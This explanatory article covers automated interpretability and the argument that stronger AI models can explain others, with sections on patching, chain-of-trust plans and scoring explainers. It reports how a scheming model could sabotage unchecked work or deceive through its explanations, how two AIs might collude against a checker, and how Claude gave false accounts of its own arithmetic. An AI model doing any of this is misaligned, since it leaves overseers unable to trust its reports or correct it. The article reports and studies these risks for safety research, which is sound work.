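# Using More Capable AI Models to Interpret Other Models: The Bootstrapping Argument

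## What does it mean for one AI model to interpret another?

Interpretability is the study of how an AI model arrives at its outputs, and automated interpretability is the use of other AI models to do some or all of that study. It involves a subject model, whose workings somebody wants to understand, and an explainer model, which produces the explanation. The explainer may be far larger than the subject, or a copy of it. Most of the research concerns large language models, programs that take in text and predict how it continues. These programs follow rules that come from training rather than being written by the companies that build them. The rules take the form of billions of numbers, which are all a person sees on opening the file.

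### Weights, activations, features and circuits

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026). The model turns each token into a list of numbers, which a series of layers revises one after another. It then uses the final revision to compute a probability for every token that might come next.

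Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They stay the same whatever the user types, and "70B" in a model's name means it has about 70 billion of them. Activations are the numbers the network computes from a particular input, so they change with every word. In Llama-3.1-8B, each layer updates a list of 4,096 activations for each token.

Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and neurons, which work on one token at a time. A neuron outputs a single number, and it "fires" when that number is high. If a neuron fires on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" and stays near zero on everything else a researcher tries, "city names" is a decent first guess at what it responds to.

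Real neurons often respond to more than one concept. A famous example, which Cammarata retells in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is a neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads concepts across many neurons. If so, a researcher should look for a city *direction*, a particular pattern across all 4,096 numbers, rather than a city neuron. The researcher can measure how far an activation lines up with that direction by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. A direction that seems to stand for one concept is called a feature. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature that is active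 on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris".

Nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that proposes them. It rewrites an activation *h* as a weighted sum,

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

where each *d* is a direction from a fixed dictionary and each *f* gives the strength of that direction on the current token. Training pushes the sum to match *h* while keeping almost all the *f*'s at zero. For the token "Paris", a handful of entries might remain: one for city names, say, and one for France. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, describes these dictionaries as overcomplete, meaning that they have more entries than the activation has numbers. The one that Li and colleagues use for Llama-3.1-8B has about 131,000 entries per layer, 32 times the length of the activation.

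The need for this machinery is now disputed. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition. Much of the early work rested on the image model InceptionV1, whose last layer looked too mixed up to interpret. Cammarata finds that with later architectural improvements, and the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis. If it holds, an explainer could study neurons directly, without the errors of an SAE's approximate copy, though someone would still have to work out what each neuron does.

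Interpreting a model also requires understanding how its components work together. A circuit is a set of connected components that carries out a particular task. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced a circuit in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote the answer "Austin". A shortcut that skips the Texas step runs in parallel.

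### The shortage of human labour

People did much of that tracing by hand. They looked at passages on which a feature fired, named the feature, and grouped related features. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary of the work, reports that each circuit took a few hours of human effort, even on prompts of only tens of words. The dictionary behind the circuits (strictly a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE) holds 30 million features. At one minute per feature, which is optimistic, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need 250 years to label them all. Tracing every circuit would take even longer, because each traced circuit is specific to a prompt and the number of possible prompts is unlimited. Even with this effort, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

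Interpreting small models is also slow. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) calls human expertise a bottleneck and observes that circuit analysis has typically taken several researchers and a lot of time. One circuit the paper lists has 18 attention heads in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards. Another has 64 attention heads in the larger LLaMA-7B.

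Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has shifted from its long-term programme of decomposing whole networks toward research that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Researchers don't need a label for every feature, but to find out why a model misbehaved they have to search, because they don't know beforehand which of 30 million features were involved. Gordon (2024), in *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, a news report from MIT, had already concluded that explaining every computation in models the size of GPT-4 would almost certainly require more automation, perhaps by AI models themselves. The bootstrapping argument builds on this conclusion, holding that growing AI capability can supply enough interpretive work to keep growing AI systems understandable.

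### Four jobs for an explainer

The simplest task is to label a component. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes how OpenAI did this in 2023. OpenAI's researchers ran text through GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, and recorded where a given neuron fired. They showed the passages where it fired most strongly to the much larger GPT-4, which wrote a short description. For a neuron that fires on city names, GPT-4 would see passages with "Tokyo" and "Paris" marked as high and would ideally answer "city names". Another model then predicted the neuron's activations from the description alone, and the researchers scored the description by how closely the predictions matched the real activations.

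An explainer can choose its own experiments instead of relying only on the examples it receives. Gordon describes AI systems that do this, called interpretability agents. To study an artificial neuron, such an agent might try "tree", "happiness" and "car", see that the neuron responds to "car", and then try planes and boats to find where the response stops.

Explaining a circuit is harder, since a component's role depends on the task. Haklay and colleagues gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 a task, 20 example prompts and a list of the components in the circuit, so the agent did not have to find them itself. In one task, the subject model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The agent ran experiments on each component and described what it does, and Claude then grouped the components by function.

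An explainer can also read the subject model's weights without running the model or seeing its activations. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 raw weights of a small network and asked which game the network had learned to play. Without tools, Astra answered Breakout, with 99 percent confidence. How it gets such answers is less clear. A follow-up experiment in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) found that the reading looked more like local arithmetic plus prior guesses than like following a computation through the weights.

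The remaining job is to translate activations into text. A translation describes the whole activation at one moment on one input, whereas a label describes one component across many inputs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to turn an activation into a description and another to try to rebuild the activation from that description. When the subject model is partway through a rhyming couplet, for example, the description might be that it is planning to end on "rabbit". The method is attractive because its output is already in words, whereas trained researchers still have to interpret what SAEs produce. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), warns that the descriptions can be wrong and sometimes include details that were never in the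 input.

### Asking the model itself

Asking a model in conversation how it reached its answer would take far less work, but the reply is also generated text, and the model can write a good explanation without any access to the computation that produced the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 did not match its internal computation. It answered 95 and, when asked how, described the method children learn at school: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens. Its features instead computed the sum along two parallel paths, without carrying. One estimated the sum at somewhere near 92, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together these gave 95.

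Anthropic suggests that the model's explanation of its arithmetic differs from its computation because it learned the two separately. It learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but it had to learn to do arithmetic inside its own layers, without human examples showing it how. Nothing in that process forces the two to agree, so the model gives a plausible but false explanation that describes how people add.

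A model's account of its own reasoning is sometimes accurate. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64 in writing, Anthropic found internal features for the intermediate step it described, computing the square root of 64. When Claude had to take the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that Anthropic could find no trace of. A reader who saw only the two written answers could not tell which account was accurate. Li and colleagues try to address this problem by training models to describe their own internals, using the results of outside experiments as the correct answers, rather than simply asking a model and trusting its reply.

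### Observing and intervening

An explanation is faithful when it describes the computation the subject model actually performs. Neither sounding plausible nor the explainer's confidence is evidence that an explanation is faithful.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) separates two kinds of test. An observational test checks when a component fires. If a neuron's label is "city names", it should fire on all city names and on nothing else, so failing to fire on "Osaka" or firing on "pizza" counts against the label. But a neuron could pass this test perfectly and still have no influence on the model's output. The paper describes this as the difference between information that a model *encodes* and information that it *uses*. Only an intervention can show use, by changing the component while leaving the rest of the model alone and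 checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

The standard intervention is activation patching, which Li and colleagues illustrate with two prompts, "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of".

1. Run the model on the Rome prompt and save its activations. The model should predict "Italy".
2. Run it on the Paris prompt. It should predict "France".
3. Run the Paris prompt again, but at one chosen layer and token, overwrite the activation with the one saved from the Rome run. Let the later layers carry on from there.
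4. Compare the new prediction with "France".

In symbols, with *x* for the Paris prompt, *x*′ for the Rome prompt and *h* for the chosen activation, the effect of the patch is

*d*( *M*(*x*), *M*(*x*; *h*(*x*) ← *h*(*x*′)) )

where *M* is the model's output and *d* is some measure of the difference between two outputs. If the prediction swings to "Italy", the activation carried the information about which city the prompt names. Researchers usually repeat the patch at every layer and position to map where that information sits.

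Lincroft and colleagues took a model's layer-20 activation at the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and moved it into a prompt about the Colosseum. The model's answer changed from Rome to Paris. When they instead read the same activation by converting it into the words closest to it, "France" came first and "Paris" only third.

Researchers can also set an activation to zero, a cruder intervention called ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer patching because it is more selective. Zeroing removes all the information the activation holds, including that the text is in English, whereas a patch from a matched prompt changes only what differs between the prompts.

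The same selectivity limits what researchers can find by patching. Paris and Rome are both cities, so a "city names" feature has about the same value in both runs, and swapping one value for the other has almost no effect, even if the model relies heavily on the feature. To test that feature, a researcher would need a second prompt whose subject is not a city.

A patch that changes nothing can also mislead. If two attention heads both carry the name of the city, replacing the output of one has no effect because the other still supplies the name, so neither looks important alone. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore distinguish patches that show a component is *sufficient* to restore a behaviour from patches in the opposite direction that show it is *necessary* to keep it, and neither result implies the other.

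Even a successful patch can give a false picture of the mechanism. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, describes a case from Makelov and colleagues in which the patched direction combined two components. One tracked the concept but had no connection to the output, and the other could affect the output but was normally inactive. The patch changed the answer by passing the signal from the first component to the second, a route the model had not been using before the intervention.

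## What is the bootstrapping argument?

The bootstrapping argument is that more capable AI could make up for the shortage of people to interpret AI models. Progress in AI produces models that are harder to understand, but also models that are better at interpreting others. If the interpreting models improve fast enough, people need not fall behind. OpenAI made this argument in 2023, when it published GPT-4's descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. The vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly, and GPT-4 performed worse than people. OpenAI still thought the approach was promising because it expected smarter models to write better explanations, so the approach "scales with the pace of AI development".

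Most people who make this argument apply it to AI safety research as a whole, with interpretation as one part of the work. For interpretation alone, it has four premises:

1. Interpretation is work that capable models can do.
2. Models get better at it at least as fast as they get harder to interpret.
3. Somebody can catch the explainers' errors.
4. Trust in one explainer can carry over to the next.

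If only the first premise is true, AI can relieve the labour shortage for models about as difficult as today's, but we can't conclude that it will do the same for later ones. If models' skill also keeps pace with the difficulty, AI will be able to produce explanations of every new model, but some will be false and nobody will know which. If the errors can also be caught, people can rely on the explanations, whoever wrote them.

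The first three premises give people reliable explanations as long as they can check those explanations themselves. When they can't, the argument also depends on the fourth premise, about trust. Some explanations may take people too long to check or may use concepts that no person has, so an earlier model has to check them instead. People can rely on its verdict only if the trust it earned on simpler models is still justified for the harder one.

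Let *D*(*c*) be the difficulty of explaining a model of capability *c*, and let *S*(*c*) be the greatest difficulty that a model of capability *c* can handle. Models can explain their equals when *S*(*c*) ≥ *D*(*c*). If *S* starts below *D* and both rise at the same rate, *S* never reaches *D*. In OpenAI's experiment, scores rose with more capable explainers and fell with larger subject models, which is evidence that both *S* and *D* increase with capability.

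### Three versions of the argument

How much skill an explainer needs depends on which model it explains. The easiest case is a stronger model explaining a weaker one, as GPT-4 did with GPT-2 XL. This requires *S*(strong) ≥ *D*(weak), which gets easier to meet every year because explainers improve while GPT-2 XL stays the same.

This version doesn't work for the most capable model, because no stronger model exists to explain it. A company could use a better, unreleased model to explain the one it sells, but it would then have no stronger model to explain the unreleased one. This gap is serious because OpenAI's eventual aim was to interpret its largest models and find safety problems in them before and after release. Work on weaker models may still help indirectly. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, notes in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) that many features recur across different image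 models, so each one researchers identify gives them a starting point for understanding future models. Someone still has to examine each new model to check whether it has a given feature and to find any new ones.

A model can also explain an equally capable model, or a copy of itself. Such an explainer exists as soon as the model it explains does, so this version of the argument applies even to the most capable model. In the interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's team on controlling AI much smarter than people, gave a reason to think that copies make good checkers: if a model can hide malicious code in a program, another copy of it should know enough to spot the code.

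A model may detect a flaw in an answer without reporting it, and Leike proposed a way to measure how often this happens. Researchers plant flaws in good answers and train one copy of the model to tell the flawed answers from the good ones, which shows what the model can detect. They then ask another copy to criticise the same answers and count how often it mentions the flaw. If the trained copy detects nine flaws in ten but the critic mentions only five, for example, the model can detect problems that it doesn't report. A small gap between the two rates is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't rule out flaws that the model can't detect at all, because those lower both rates without widening the gap.

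In the chain version, each model that passes its checks helps to explain the next. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute describe and criticise this plan in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, numbering the models Agent 0, Agent 1 and so on. The plan requires that Agent 0 is not scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Agent 0 then gathers evidence about whether Agent 1 is scheming, and Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2. The hope is that each step up in capability is small enough for the earlier agent to assess the later one. Because Agent 1 will also do research, the assessment has to cover whether anyone will be able to judge that research. Interpretation is one of several kinds of evidence in this plan, alongside behavioural tests.

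The chain applies to the most capable model because that model is always its newest link. But here the explainer is weaker than its subject, so the requirement becomes *S*(*c*ₙ) ≥ *D*(*c*ₙ₊₁), which is the hardest of the three to meet. A developer can make it easier by taking smaller steps in capability, but more steps mean more chances for error. The developer can also have the new model explain itself and use the old one only to check the explanation, which helps if checking is easier than explaining.

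### How the idea developed

The idea goes back at least to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), which the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger wrote after long exchanges with Olah and presents as an interpretation of Olah's beliefs. Olah expected models to get harder to interpret, then easier, then harder again as they became more capable. Very simple models are easy to interpret. Somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the right concepts and use muddled ones instead. Stronger models have clearer concepts, and Olah had found the image model InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. Around human level the trend would reverse, as models began using concepts that were still clear but alien to people.

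Hubinger suggested that this last rise in difficulty occurs only because an unaided human does the interpreting. With an "amplified overseer", roughly a person working with AI assistants, interpretability might keep improving or at least level off. This is the central step of the bootstrapping argument, although Hubinger gave it two sentences and claimed only that it was plausible.

Three years later, Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu turned a similar idea into a research plan in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend, and they thought it would be very hard to find a method that works for models at any level of capability. They proposed building a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people and help align its own successors. People would move from doing the research to reviewing it.

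The plan relies on their belief that alignment research is much easier to evaluate than to produce. They had some evidence from a simpler task, in which people who read a model's criticisms of a summary found 50 percent more flaws in it. They also warned that relying on an AI assistant for evaluation could amplify the assistant's biases, and that the weakest model capable of helping might already be too dangerous to use.

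In 2023 OpenAI gave the plan a team, a fifth of the computing power it had secured, and a four-year deadline. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) lists automated interpretability as a way to search a model for "problematic internals". Leike told Filan that people couldn't do this by hand because a method has to be detailed enough not to miss what a single neuron does and also cover the entire model. The first automated researchers would start by aligning the next version of themselves, not superintelligence. That version could then tackle a wider range of problems, and so "bootstrap" upwards. However, Leike didn't think the plan depended on interpretability, and saw a good chance of solving alignment by studying behaviour alone.

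Olah was more reluctant to give this work to AI. In *Interpretability Dreams*, published six weeks before OpenAI announced its team, Olah accepts that interpretability may have to "hitch itself to the same exponential trend" as AI. Olah would still prefer that people do the analysis, partly as a matter of taste, and compares automated interpretability to the proof of the four colour theorem, which computers produced and no person can follow. Olah also has the practical worry that if AI audits AI, people have to trust the auditor. Olah thinks there are probably clever ways around this, but that many of them would make interpretability fail in the same situations as other safety methods. As a compromise, Olah suggests letting AI speed up the research while people verify the important parts.

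In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a "race between interpretability and model intelligence". Anthropic was already using AI to label features, and Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. He accepted that models can do some of the work but was much less sure that the work would be finished in time. He thought a reliable "MRI for AI" would probably arrive within 5 to 10 years, whereas AI equal to a whole country of geniuses might arrive in 2026 or 2027. He didn't count on AI labour to close that gap. Instead, he called for more researchers, and for export controls to give them more time.

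Amodei also wanted developers to treat interpretability like a hidden exam. If they train a model to look good under interpretability tools, the tools stop giving independent evidence about it. The same would apply to a chain in which every model trains against the previous model's findings.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (Steinhardt, 2025) proposes training a specialist assistant to explain a subject model. Researchers pick a task that no system could do well without learning something about the subject model's internals, such as predicting the result of an intervention, and train the assistant on it with large amounts of data. In one such system, an encoder compresses the subject model's activations into a short list of concepts, which people can inspect, and a decoder has to answer questions about the subject model's behaviour from that list alone.

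An assistant of this kind could become superhuman at interpretation without being a powerful general-purpose model. Its skill could improve ahead of general progress in AI, which makes the premise about pace easier to satisfy. A narrow tool may also need less trust than a general agent. Steinhardt presumes that a large enough assistant with enough data would come to understand the subject completely, but this is still a conjecture. Steinhardt also suggests rewarding assistants for claims that people can test, which would build some of the checking into training.

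### Objections to the premises

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects nearly every step of this reasoning in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He expects an AI's thoughts to be so alien that they would translate badly into anything people could understand. He made this claim about GPT-3 as well as future systems, and later findings count against it. For example, researchers found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that correspond to the human concepts of Dallas and Texas. But the same researchers found no satisfying explanation for about three-quarters of the prompts they tried, and Olah also expected models beyond human level to have alien concepts.

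Yudkowsky also argues that people can't check the output of an AI smarter than they are, because they can't foresee what its plans would do in the world. This argument is weaker against explanations than against plans, because a researcher can test a claim about an activation by patching it and seeing whether the output changes as predicted, which doesn't require foreseeing distant consequences. A related point, which is harder to answer, is that a model that understands its situation can choose its visible outputs, including its explanations, to deceive people.

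Yudkowsky also doesn't think that one AI can safely check another once both can reason about each other's code. In his example, an AI with a hidden goal of making staples submits a dangerous design to a checker with a hidden goal of making paperclips. The designer commits to sharing the universe with the checker if the checker approves the design. If such bargains are possible, they undermine both the copy version and the chain. But Yudkowsky says that human-level AI couldn't make them, so the objection applies only to the later links of a chain.

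Yudkowsky would object that, even if the whole argument succeeded, finding out that a medium-strength model is planning to kill people doesn't tell anyone how to build a stronger model that isn't. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) offers the partial reply that evidence of danger can persuade people to hold back.

Carlsmith is generally more hopeful and sees evaluation as one of the main difficulties. Research is easier to judge when experiments can prove it wrong. Carlsmith puts circuit tracing in this group, along with physics and biology, and contrasts it with philosophy and futurism, where people can do little but think and argue. That makes interpretation one of the better candidates for automation. Carlsmith isn't sure how much huge amounts of expert-level interpretability research would help people decide when to trust AI, but guesses it would help quite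 a lot.

Carlsmith also describes a way to extend trust from tasks people can check to tasks they can't. Suppose people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some evidence that it will also do well on level 3. Researchers could likewise test explainers on networks that people already understand before using them on networks that nobody does. Carlsmith points out that the method fails on a scheming model, because such a model could do honest work at the levels people can grade and sabotage the rest.

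### A chain of ten links

A small calculation illustrates how much depends on catching errors. The numbers are invented, and the errors are independent of one another. Suppose that a chain has ten links, each of them one model's judgement about the next, and that each link is right with probability 0.95. The probability that all ten are right is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

Now add a check that catches four errors in five, and suppose that people repair every error it catches. The chance of an error at each link falls from 0.05 to 0.01, so each link is right with probability 0.99, and

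0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90.

An unchecked explainer would have to make only a fifth as many mistakes to do as well as a checked one. The difference between them grows with the length of the chain. If a developer halves the size of each step, the chain needs 20 links. Unless the smaller steps make each judgement more accurate, the chain is right with probability 0.36 without checks and 0.82 with them. If people catch an error they can't fix, they have to stop the chain there, but they know that they have failed.

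Real errors are unlikely to be independent. Bowkis and colleagues point out that AIs doing research may share weights, training data and methods, and so make the same mistakes. They imagine ten papers by Agent N, each with evidence that Agent N+1 isn't scheming. To put numbers on their example, suppose Agent N+1 is scheming and each paper has a one-in-ten chance of missing it. If the papers fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If they all rest on a single assumption, and all fail when it is false, the chance is one in ten.

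A chain, by contrast, succeeds only if every link is right, and errors that cluster together can even raise the chance of that. The chain becomes less reliable when the checker shares the explainer's errors. If the checker cannot detect half of the explainer's mistakes and catches four in five of the others, it catches only two in five overall. Each link is then right with probability 0.97, and the probability that all ten links are right drops from 0.90 to 0.74.

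The bootstrapping argument therefore depends heavily on checks, especially ones that don't fail on the same cases as the explainer. Even the 0.95 in this example would have to come from a check. If the true figure were 0.70, the explanations might look just as convincing, but the chance that all ten links were right would be about 3 percent.

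## Do stronger models explain neurons and features better?

Since 2023, researchers have been able to score an explanation of a single neuron or feature by how well it predicts that component's activity, regardless of who wrote it. They can use these scores to test whether more capable models write better explanations. In 2023, more capable models did, but later comparisons found much smaller gains. The explainers may have become good enough, the score may no longer detect improvements, or many components may have no good short explanation.

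### Scoring an explanation

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) introduced the score. The method uses a subject model (GPT-2 XL), an explainer (GPT-4) and a simulator (also GPT-4), which predicts the neuron's activations without seeing them.

1. Run the subject model on 50,000 pieces of text and record how strongly the neuron fires on every token.
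2. Show the explainer the 20 pieces with the strongest activations, listing each token beside its activation on a scale from 0 to 10. The explainer writes a short description.
3. Give the simulator the description and some text without the activations. For each token it assigns probabilities to the numbers 0 to 10, and their weighted average is the simulated activation. A 70 percent chance of 9 and a 30 percent chance of 8, for example, make 8.7.
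4. Correlate the simulated activations with the real ones.

With *aᵢ* for the real activation on token *i*, *sᵢ* for the simulated one, and bars for averages, the simulation score is

score = Σ(*aᵢ* − *ā*)(*sᵢ* − *s̄*) / √( Σ(*aᵢ* − *ā*)² · Σ(*sᵢ* − *s̄*)² )

The score is 1 when the simulated activations rise and fall exactly in step with the real ones, and about 0 when the two are unrelated.

Suppose a neuron fires strongly on "Tokyo" and weakly on "Paris". The table gives invented activations for a six-token text, with predictions based on two possible descriptions of the neuron.

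| | Flights | from | Tokyo | to | Paris | leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Simulated from "city names" | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Simulated from "Japanese cities" | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The real activations average 2 and the "city names" predictions average 3. The products of their deviations from these averages add up to 72, and the squared deviations add up to 80 and 108, so "city names" scores 72/√(80 × 108) ≈ 0.77. "Japanese cities" scores 72/√(80 × 67.5) ≈ 0.98. Predicting 9 for "Tokyo" instead of 10 does not by itself lower the score, because correlation does not depend on scale.

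The correlation counts every token equally, even where the neuron makes no difference to the output. Atkinson and Feucht describe a stricter version that Bills and colleagues regarded as the gold standard. It replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while the subject model runs, and measures how much the output probabilities change. For comparison, it does the same with the neuron's average activation.

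ablation score = 1 − (mean change using simulated activations) / (mean change using the neuron's average)

A description scores 1 if the output stays the same and 0 if it does no better than the average. This score takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

### What GPT-4 achieved in 2023

OpenAI reported explanations scoring at least 0.8 for more than 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, well under 1 percent. Most of those neurons were not very interesting, and GPT-4 failed to explain many of the more interesting neurons well.

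More capable explainers scored higher, but Atkinson and Feucht describe the improvement as slow, and GPT-4 still did worse than people. A larger simulator also raised scores, which complicates the comparison between explainers because a poor simulator can misapply a good description and give it a low score. GPT-4 also did better when it proposed possible counterexamples and revised its description based on the neuron's responses to them.

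Changing the component being explained had a much larger effect. Bills and colleagues started from a random direction in activation space, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted the direction to better match the simulator's predictions, and repeated these steps. In layer 10, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Some of that increase was guaranteed, because the procedure adjusts the direction to raise the score. But GPT-4 wrote the explanations in both cases, so the neurons' low scores can't have been due only to the limits of its ability.

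### Detection and fuzzing

By 2024 many researchers were labelling SAE features instead of neurons, and simulation suits these less well. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) points out that a feature fires in less than 0.01 percent of the relevant contexts, yet simulation is usually tested on contexts where it does fire. EleutherAI, the research group behind that work, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, but a simulator that marked every "stop" could still achieve a high correlation, because the test text would contain few cases where "stop" appears and the feature doesn't fire.

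EleutherAI's open-source library, Delphi, instead treats a description as a rule for sorting text. It offers two main scores:

- **Detection.** A scoring model reads the description and several passages, and picks out the passages in which the feature fires somewhere.
- **Fuzzing.** The passages arrive with some tokens marked, and the scoring model judges whether the marks are on tokens where the feature fires.

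Guessing scores about 0.50 on both fuzzing and detection. A description can score well on one and poorly on the other. For example, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, because it identified the right words but was too vague about the sentences they appear in.

Fuzzing and detection are both much cheaper than simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B would cost about $680 by fuzzing, $590 by detection and $3,600 by the cheaper form of simulation. They also had people rate 81 descriptions, and these ratings correlated best with fuzzing scores (rank correlation 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

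### Larger, better-trained and better-equipped explainers

Paulo and colleagues used these scores to compare explainers on more than 500 features. Larger explainers scored higher, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the strongest models, did not score much higher than Llama 3.1 70B, and both were close to a human. The researchers had tuned their prompts for Llama, so Claude might have done better with prompts tuned for it. The human comparison is also rough. In EleutherAI's earlier version, one researcher labelled 35 features and the models labelled 350.

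Training an explainer for the task can make up for its smaller size. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research lab Transluce had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then trained it on the highest-scoring ones. Taking the best of many attempts helps because their scores vary widely. For one neuron that fires on fragments like those in "LAB" and "CAB", five descriptions scored 0.04, 0.28, 0.86, 0.01 and 0.08. Choi and colleagues then used the trained explainer's best descriptions to train a model with only 8 billion weights, which outscored the GPT-4o-mini explainer.

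On 100 neurons, the trained GPT-4o-mini averaged a simulation score of 0.61, and a human expert, one of the authors, averaged 0.55. The expert could see each description's score and revise the description to raise it. The scores may be biased toward GPT-4o-mini, because Choi and colleagues had trained the simulator on machine-written descriptions. With an ordinary Llama 70B as the simulator, the averages were 0.38 and 0.34, so GPT-4o-mini still led, but by less.

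With more attempts, the average score of the best description rises more and more slowly towards a limit, following a power law. Training the explainer raised that limit, and an untrained explainer needed about 150 attempts to match the score the trained one reached with 50. So the explainer causes at least part of the levelling-off. But because the training rewarded high scores, some of the gain may come from the explainer learning what suits the simulator. Choi and colleagues warn that their simulator could learn to link descriptions to activations in ways that make no sense to people.

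Researchers can also change the language of the descriptions. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write descriptions in a structured notation and then evaluate them. The notation distinguishes between an exact string, any form of a word, and a category such as colours. Descriptions in the notation scored about as well as those in ordinary English. But when 24 AI experts had to write phrases that would make a feature fire, and one that narrowly wouldn't, they did as well or better with the notation on 9 of 12 features. Descriptions with similar scores can evidently differ in how well they help people understand a feature.

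Researchers can also give an explainer tools and more time. Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent on Claude Haiku 4.5 that could write test sentences, try to disprove its own hypothesis, and amplify a feature to see how the subject model's output changed. They compared it with Delphi running on the same Claude model, and with human experts who had similar tools. The percentages below are averages over 27 features of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The embedding score uses a text-matching model to measure how well a description retrieves the passages where the feature fires.

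| | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1 | 78.8 | 87.5 | 83.8 |
| Agent | 80.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 |
| Human experts | 58.0 | 58.9 | 85.9 | 67.6 |

The experts' explanations were no worse by Parkhamchuk and Payne's own standards, which included covering weak activations and mentioning effects on the output. For one feature, Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5 percent on detection. The human label, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59 percent. A short rule is easier for the scoring model to apply than a careful one with several conditions. Unlike the Transluce expert, these experts weren't trying to raise the score.

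On one feature, the agent reworded its description 45 times for a 2 percent gain, without running another experiment. It rarely used its tool for amplifying features, because describing a feature's effect on the output doesn't improve detection or fuzzing scores. But it found better answers on some features where Delphi had failed. Delphi described one feature as responding to the word "on", while the agent correctly traced it to nouns about television.

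### How much of a score is chance?

When the differences between explainers are this small, the score's reliability matters. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same features repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure each time: the source of the text, the random draw of test passages, the explainer, or the wording of the description. They measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 is perfect, and they count anything under 0.5 as poor.

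For detection scores, reliability was 0.75 and 0.85 on the two subject models when the explainer was switched between Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini. It was only 0.18 and 0.07 when the explainer stayed the same and new test passages were drawn. For most of the scores, the ten best features on one draw of passages overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. Fuzzing scores were unreliable under every change, even rewording the description. The type of SAE, which many papers use these scores to compare, mattered less than the procedural choices combined.

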